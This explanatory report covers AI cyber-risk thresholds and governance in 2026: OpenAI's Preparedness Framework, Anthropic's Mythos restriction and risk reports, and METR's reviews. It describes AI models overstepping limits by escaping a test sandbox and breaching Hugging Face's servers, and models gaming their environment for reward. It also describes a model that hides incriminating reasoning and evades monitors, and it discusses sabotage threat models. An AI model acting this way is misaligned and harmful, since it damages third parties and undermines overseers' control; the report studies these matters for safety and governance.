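Most companies' cyber thresholds are yes-or-no tests that, like the biological ones, depend on undefined words. The AI company Magic is an exception, with a threshold that includes at least a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, would use Bayesian networks to monitor thresholds. A network could estimate the probability that the risk was low, medium, high or intolerable, and assessors would update it as new evidence arrived.

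In the proposal's phishing example, a network connects the quality of AI-written messages, the strength of email filters and other factors to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Keeping them fixed can change the estimate. In one experiment cited in the Berkeley paper, people clicked on 54% of automated, personalised phishing emails, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. Suppose that ordinary filters let through half of all phishing emails and AI filters let through a tenth. If both sides adopted AI, the share of emails that led to a click would fall from 6% to 5.4%. An analyst who kept the old filters in the model would predict a rise to 27%.

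The Berkeley network is only an illustration, and its builders have not yet gathered the data to fill it in. Even a complete network would not show how much risk is intolerable, which the proposal treats as a question for society.

### Comparing the models with the attacks of 2026

Some of SaferAI's forecasts were for a future AI that had mastered the Cybench benchmark. By 2026 the best models were solving about 93% of it, as the first section noted, so those forecasts now partly applied to current attacks.

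In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). At that pace, the October total would be about 1,600, more than eight times the monthly level in spring.

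These reports support the models' general prediction that better AI would lead to more successful attacks. They are harder to reconcile with the finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver. Faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks suggest that each attacker was trying more often, as the DeepMind team's emphasis on speed and scale would imply. But persistence can also raise the success rate, and the British report does not separate the two effects. The importance of basic security practice is another reason to doubt models that leave out changes in defence.

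The Japanese figures are more precise, but they count only reported breaches. In the worked example, AI raises the number of successful attacks from 10 to 28.8 a year. The same rise could come from 288 attackers who make two attempts each and still succeed only 5% of the time. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need to know how many attackers were active and how often they failed. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims cannot report attacks they never noticed. The Japanese figures also leave out the size of losses. A breach at one supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers.

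Working out how much of a rise AI caused is harder still. A stolen password or piece of malware may show no trace of the tools behind it, and the developer of an open model cannot see how people use copies on their own computers. The best evidence comes from companies that can observe their own users. The Berkeley paper describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Even then, an analyst must estimate what the attackers would have achieved without AI. The criminal might have achieved very little, but a state agency could have assigned more people to the work.

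A Bayesian network can show how much a rise in attacks should change an analyst's mind. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals in a country have widely adopted a new AI tool. A surge in breaches is 80% likely if they have and 20% likely if they have not. After a surge, the probability of wide adoption rises to 80%. The analyst then learns that criminals had also found a serious flaw in popular software, which makes a surge 90% likely with the AI tool and 80% likely without it. The surge is now only weak evidence of adoption, and the probability falls to 53%. SaferAI built its networks mainly to calculate total risk from the factors, and Murray and colleagues caution that the networks do not support every kind of reasoning from outcomes back to causes.

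Longer records also don't show how much of a rise in attacks is due to AI. The Berkeley paper cites a rise in recorded phishing attacks from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period, but how people work and how criminals operate also changed in many other ways over those years. Regulators could improve the evidence by asking victims to report failed attacks, the method used and any signs of AI, and by asking AI companies to share what they know about the same cases.

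### False precision

The obvious criticism of SaferAI's figures is that they are falsely precise. A figure such as $103 million comes from a language model's guesses about what a set of hacking exercises implies for criminals, but it looks like a measurement. Readers may remember the number and forget the uncertainty, as with the 1975 reactor study. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and recommend them mainly for comparisons.

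Murray and colleagues reply that vague judgements also contain estimates, which nobody can check. A company that expects "significant" uplift can claim to have been right almost whatever happens. They point out that if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and losses barely change, reviewers can look for the mistake. Publishing numbers also helps specialists see where they disagree, as in the pilot, where the two groups interpreted the same exercises differently.

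This reply is persuasive for individual factors but weaker for the totals. If investigators found that the ransomware groups in the model had caused $200 million of damage in a year, that figure would fall well within both the range for the AI of late 2025 and the range for an AI that solves both benchmarks. It would also be less than twice the baseline estimate. The width of the forecast reflects uncertainty, but it also means that a single year's losses can hardly contradict it. Even these ranges may be too narrow, since they don't account for changes in defence or for paths to harm outside the model.

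Splitting the problem into small questions can also lose information. Specialists find narrow questions easier to answer, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that someone estimating a broad outcome may allow for routes the diagram leaves out. For example, a specialist might expect a profitable attack to attract more criminals until victims improve their defences, a sequence that none of the separate questions covers. SaferAI could ask some specialists to estimate the total loss directly and compare their answers with the model's estimate. A large gap would give the team a reason to look for missing steps, though it would not show which estimate was right.

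The Berkeley proposal suggests a stricter test, in which assessors would give a network only the data available before a known incident, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, and see whether it predicted the event. One incident would prove little, so assessors would need to check the network's calibration over many forecasts, as Cooke's method does with experts. If the forecasts were narrow, such as the number of attempted attacks on a group of companies over the next three months, assessors could check them soon enough to correct the network while the AI it describes is still in use.

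## Cyber thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, numerical models of cyberattacks were still too uncertain for companies to use them to decide whether to release an AI model. OpenAI relied on capability thresholds it had written in April 2025, while Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking and decided case by case. Each company held back a model that year because of its hacking ability, Anthropic in April and OpenAI in August. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

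### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sets thresholds for an ability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: analysts can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
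- *Severe*: a plausible threat model ends in harm of the size above.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using tools such as those of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

None of OpenAI's criteria requires a past incident. In 2025 three areas qualified for thresholds: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI put other abilities, such as undermining safeguards and working for long periods without direction, on a research list with no thresholds, because it could not yet measure some of them rigorously and others would cause harm only indirectly.

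Each tracked area has two levels. The cyber versions are as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Significantly increases existing routes to severe harm | Creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route, with no ready precedent |
| Cyber definition | The model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that are useful in real attacks | With tools, the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems with no human intervention; or it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal |
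| What it triggers | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

A *zero-day exploit* takes advantage of a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. A *hardened system* is one its owners have strengthened against attack.

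Test scores are only part of how OpenAI decides a model's level. The company chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence, such as probing by experts, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached it.

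### Rising scores

OpenAI's models improved at capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. At that pace, a model would score 100% about six weeks later. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

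OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main cause was the models' ability to work for extended periods. He thought defenders would easily catch the brute-force attacks this made possible. That is a reason to doubt that the exercises predicted success against a guarded network. OpenAI nevertheless treated a model as High for the first time in February 2026, about two months after the warning. It later gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol.

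### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark built from 898 real software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, the testers used versions that refused fewer hacking requests and ran them without the classifiers that block such requests in public products. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to target the company.

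The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, was the main driver of the intrusion.

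OpenAI had seen warning signs. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. The signs were precursors, like the near misses that reactor analysts study.

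### Harm without an attacker or a release

OpenAI's threat model already included something like this accident. The framework's entry for High cyber capability warns that a model able to act on its own for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the framework required safeguards for High models before external release or large-scale internal use, and it is unclear whether a test counts as either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company's monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

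OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, it had controlled the models more tightly in public use than in its own laboratory.

The risk models in the previous section start with the number of attackers. This incident had none, so the expected loss under those models would have been zero. An assessor needs a separate calculation for internal accidents, based on how many runs the developer does and how often a run crosses its boundaries. Suppose a developer does 10,000 similar runs in a month and sees no violations. By the 3/*n* rule from the reactor section, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or three violations a month. The developer can count these runs, unlike a criminal's failed attacks, because they happen on its own computers, provided its monitoring is good enough.

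The incident also exposed a problem with measuring a model's capabilities before deciding how to protect against them. Testers have to weaken a model's safeguards to find out how capable it is, so the test can be dangerous. The test environment therefore has to be secure enough for the highest level of capability the test might find.

A capability score also doesn't measure what a model will try to do. OpenAI found that models in one training run had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting their environment in unintended ways, which can reinforce the behaviour. It later built tests designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark. Astra, a newer and more capable model, made none. A threshold based only on hacking skill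 would still rank Astra as more dangerous, despite its better behaviour in these tests.

Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed similar accidents, in which their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### The pause and the release of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

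Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the pause cannot be attributed to the threshold alone. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

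The new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

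It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework, which called for a halt to development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some work and let other work continue under new controls. It could argue that Astra was only possibly Critical on 7 August, and that the new controls were the missing standard. But on 18 August it still described revising the framework as future work, although it had expected to update it before any model reached Critical.

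OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen material about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits for them.

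This is strong evidence that Astra could attack well-protected software without step-by-step guidance. It is weaker evidence that Astra met the "many" in the definition, because the expert assessments OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system. The rating therefore depended partly on how far OpenAI was willing to generalise from these assessments.

OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Most users got a version with restricted hacking abilities, and a small group of testers got access for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

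Astra itself refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer from the model. Separate classifiers and account monitoring are meant to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse.

The model's own conduct had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was less likely to violate security restrictions in ordinary tests, but a note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish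 reliability in every setting.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April without a threshold to guide it. Its February 2026 policy no longer mentioned cyber operations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the previous policy had listed them only as an ability under "active assessment", not as a formal category. Anthropic did not explain the removal, but Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think cyber risks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

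Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

The model's system card states that the decision to limit its release did not stem from the requirements of the company's policy, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier, what do I think?*. Some readers thought the policy had failed to identify a dangerous model. One replied that Anthropic might have seen a specific threat that called for a limited release, rather than the kind of general danger the policy covers. In either case, outsiders could not have predicted the restriction from the policy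 or known what would end it.

Mythos Preview might have been close to Critical under OpenAI's definitions. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But the definition of Critical requires a model to work without human intervention, and early users reported that people still had to direct it, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks but, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit, could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

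In June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk cyber tasks, while trusted partners could use Claude Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI made much the same arrangement for Astra three months later, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and developing exploits as separate skills.

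The evidence of a jump was clear for exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI could tell the two models apart with newer tests such as ExploitBench. Some people had judged them equal because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview or from benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Less than three months after the review, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench too.

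The improvement in finding flaws was harder to measure, because no suitable benchmark was difficult enough. Epoch AI instead counted reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations. The number of reports was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching. If discoveries rise in proportion to effort, an older model could have produced the May figure with 3.6 times as much searching.

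Users' reports differed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, got only one low-severity flaw from it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. It still expected that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

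### Warning time and the cost of acting early

OpenAI's thresholds gave useful warning before public release, but not enough to prevent harm during development. The company prepared for a High rating two months before it first applied one, and it strengthened Astra's safeguards before releasing the model. However, it introduced its strictest controls only after the July breach, and the research model behind most of that breach had no Critical rating, since Astra was the first model to receive one. The agents' unauthorised internet use in May gave warning about ten weeks before any test score did.

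Supporters of early action argue that defenders need a head start. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the restriction was justified because other models would soon have similar abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI can give defenders an advantage. A company cannot use that window if it waits for attacks to show that a model is dangerous.

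The potential harm can also justify a delay when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a month's delay costs $1 billion and a severe cyberattack would cost $200 billion, which is within the range OpenAI's framework covers. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of such an attack by more than half a percentage point.

Critics can reply that a delay may not lower the probability. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told Insurance Journal (2026) that Mythos was a real technical advance but that the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effect in practice. The security company AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, a restriction mainly inconveniences legitimate users. OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting the company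 relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model without them. The company must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

Companies may also have commercial reasons to exaggerate. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's announcement a marketing stunt. Epoch AI's review found a real jump in exploit development, which is evidence against the strongest version of that charge, but the review does not show that withholding the model prevented any attacks. GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe, but that model was weaker at writing exploits, and a few months without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of rare events.

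The case for acting on preliminary evidence is strongest for controls inside the company. Isolating and monitoring Astra took computing power and time, but it did not deprive network defenders of a tool. Restricting public access can do so, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. A developer therefore needs less evidence to secure its own tests than to withhold a model from outsiders, and it must secure those tests before it knows how the model will score.

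## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and its outside review

Anthropic's February 2026 policy replaced many of the company's earlier commitments with *risk reports*, which are regular written arguments about how much danger its models pose. The policy gave the company no guidance on Mythos Preview. The evaluation group METR reviewed two parts of the August 2026 report, one on models that might act against their developers' wishes and the other on AI that speeds up AI research.

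### Why Anthropic gave up its earlier commitments

Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds and implied that the company would pause if it could not apply them. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it had also hoped that each time a model crossed a threshold, there would be evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act.

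That required it to be clear when a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, neither the quick tests nor the laboratory trial of novices had settled whether its models were dangerous, so it had applied safeguards as a precaution. But a company has a weak case for asking others to act if it can't tell whether its own model is dangerous.

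The later levels would also have been very expensive. Anthropic had left them largely undefined, and it came to think that no company could meet them alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A developer that declared such a threshold crossed would have to stop work or break its promise, and Williams and Freund note that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. That incentive is more dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, because the company interpreting the evidence would suffer if it concluded that the threshold had been crossed.

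Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It also argued that if one careful developer paused, the world might become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development.

### Arguments instead of promises

The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological misuse in the first group and moved security against theft by states to the second.

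Anthropic must produce a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, states whether its models have crossed any thresholds, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. The reports also cover some unreleased models that staff use. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report. If Anthropic wants to proceed largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report.

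Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, at first disliked the change. They thought that dropping the implied pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. Anthropic would also set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact, which they compared to grading its own homework. They wanted more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for models above a certain capability.

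They became more positive after studying the details. The old promise had always contained an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Keeping the promise and then using the clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic openly admit it might not pause. They also valued the reports' coverage of internal models and the reasoning behind decisions to proceed, which no other leading developer published in a structured way.

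The August report gives their defence some support. In it, Anthropic disclosed a serious lapse in the biological protections it had announced in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This might never have come out under a policy that only required Anthropic to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold and which safeguards it then needed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports early on but had changed his mind, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

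### Rewording the threshold for automated research

AI that speeds up AI research could lead a company's models to cross every other capability threshold before anyone had finished assessing the first. Anthropic has had a threshold for this since 2024 and has repeatedly changed how it defines it.

| Policy | What a model or models must do |
|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
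| March 2025, higher level | Cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling (growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined) |
| February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year |
| July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or contribute substantially to a doubling of the rate of AI progress |

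The February version removed the entry-level threshold, along with Anthropic's promise to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. This left no formal threshold between ordinary assistance and a dramatic acceleration. In the July policy, Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

The second route in the July version requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, is a substantial cause, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

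Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, that ninefold gain would happen twice in a year, for an 81-fold improvement.

The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress averaged 1 unit a year in 2018–2024 and that the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was 1.2. Suppose also that progress today is 2.1, but would be 0.8 without AI because new ideas have become harder to find.

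| Baseline | Rate without AI help | Ratio | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2018–2024 | 1.0 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Fastest sustained rate before AI helped | 1.2 | 1.75 | No |
| Estimated rate today without AI | 0.8 | 2.6 | Yes |

Anthropic explained in July that the threshold should not count as crossed if AI only kept overall progress from slowing, however large its contribution. The company saw a good argument that, without an actual speed-up, the trend would continue rather than accelerate. It said the threshold was an attempt to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

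The July wording took effect on the 8th, one week before the cut-off date for the models in the August report. The change probably did not decide the August result. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. By that account, the company would also have been below a threshold based on the third baseline. Still, a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion, and Mowshowitz expects developers to keep rewording thresholds that their models cross without causing harm.

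### A ratio of 1.97

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR considered the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from after the model's release, such as METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the February evidence alone.

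On 5 November, Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR derived a ratio of 1.97 from one indicator and concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning, and a model can speed up research before it or its successors can cause a catastrophe.

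A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on months of work with internal data. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate was a rough doubling of the pace of progress, and that METR would not have been surprised by any ratio from 1.3 to 3. In Anthropic's example, a ratio of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold, a ratio of 1.3 would mean 17-fold, and a ratio of 3 would mean 729-fold.

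The estimate is too uncertain to settle the dispute with a sharp line at 2. If the range from 1.3 to 3 is treated as a 90% interval around 1.97, with errors that multiply or divide the estimate, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 48%. With an estimate of 2.03, it would be about 52%. Under a strict reading, only the estimate of 2.03 would cross the threshold, although the evidence would be almost the same. Halving the uncertainty would lower the 48% probability only to about 45%. To be 95% confident that the true ratio was below 2 when the estimate was 1.97, METR would have to measure it to within about 2%.

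The estimate also depends on how an analyst draws the trend. METR's main public measure was an internal version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. If such an index rose by 15 points one year and 30 the next, its rate of increase would appear to have doubled. But if 6 of the 30 points came from a single jump when the company began training a larger kind of model, the continuing rate would be 24 points a year, only 1.6 times the old one. The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* with a jump at the first Mythos model and found that a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well.

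The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models could support that account but the internal ones rule it out. Even dprkay agrees that METR's evidence refutes a jump with no later acceleration. An outsider who tracked only released models could therefore have missed the acceleration.

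Under the policy, AI's share of the acceleration also matters. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8). That is below 2, but the policy requires only that AI be a plausible and substantial cause of a doubling.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the rate of progress implies a much larger speed-up in research labour. If labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to discoveries, output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithmic progress must more than double for total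 progress to double. After allowing for this and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of very roughly 10 times. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times. The closeness of the two numbers offers limited reassurance, because one depends on a simple economic model and the other is the kind of self-report that METR had distrusted in May.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that month it declared that it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on progress it had already observed.

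Acting on a forecast gave the company more time to prepare and avoided an argument over whether 1.97 was close enough to 2. But the policy already included the words "observe or expect" in August. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the company's expectations should have changed sooner, because its forecasts depend on data about unreleased models.

The declaration was easier to make than it would have been under the old policy, because it did not imply a pause. But Anthropic now has to pursue stronger security and keep comprehensive records of its AI development. It must also delay development if, by its own judgment, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

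### The argument that misalignment risk is low

The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misaligned models, meaning models with goals or tendencies their developers did not intend. Such a model, if it had wide access inside an AI company, could sabotage the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. It concentrated on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2.

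The case consists of eight claims:

| | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low. |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely. |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low. |
| 5 | If misalignment is known or depends on context, safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe. |
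| 6 | If misalignment is unknown and pervasive, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient. |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. |

Claim 1 is directly about limited capability: a model that is bad at acting in secret will probably get caught, whatever its goals are. Claims 3, 5 and 6 also rely on this limit. A model that could reliably hide its goals might pass the tests behind claim 3, and one that could act unnoticed might evade the safeguards in claims 5 and 6. Three of the four limitations Anthropic lists would weaken the support that limited capability gives these claims. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

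Under its policy, Anthropic accepts arguments of this kind while danger is only just plausible, but expects developers to add other evidence as the danger becomes harder to rule out. Mythos 5 was already close to the point where other evidence is expected. In June, METR (2026) tested the model's general skill, not its ability to act in secret. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices in an open-ended research task.

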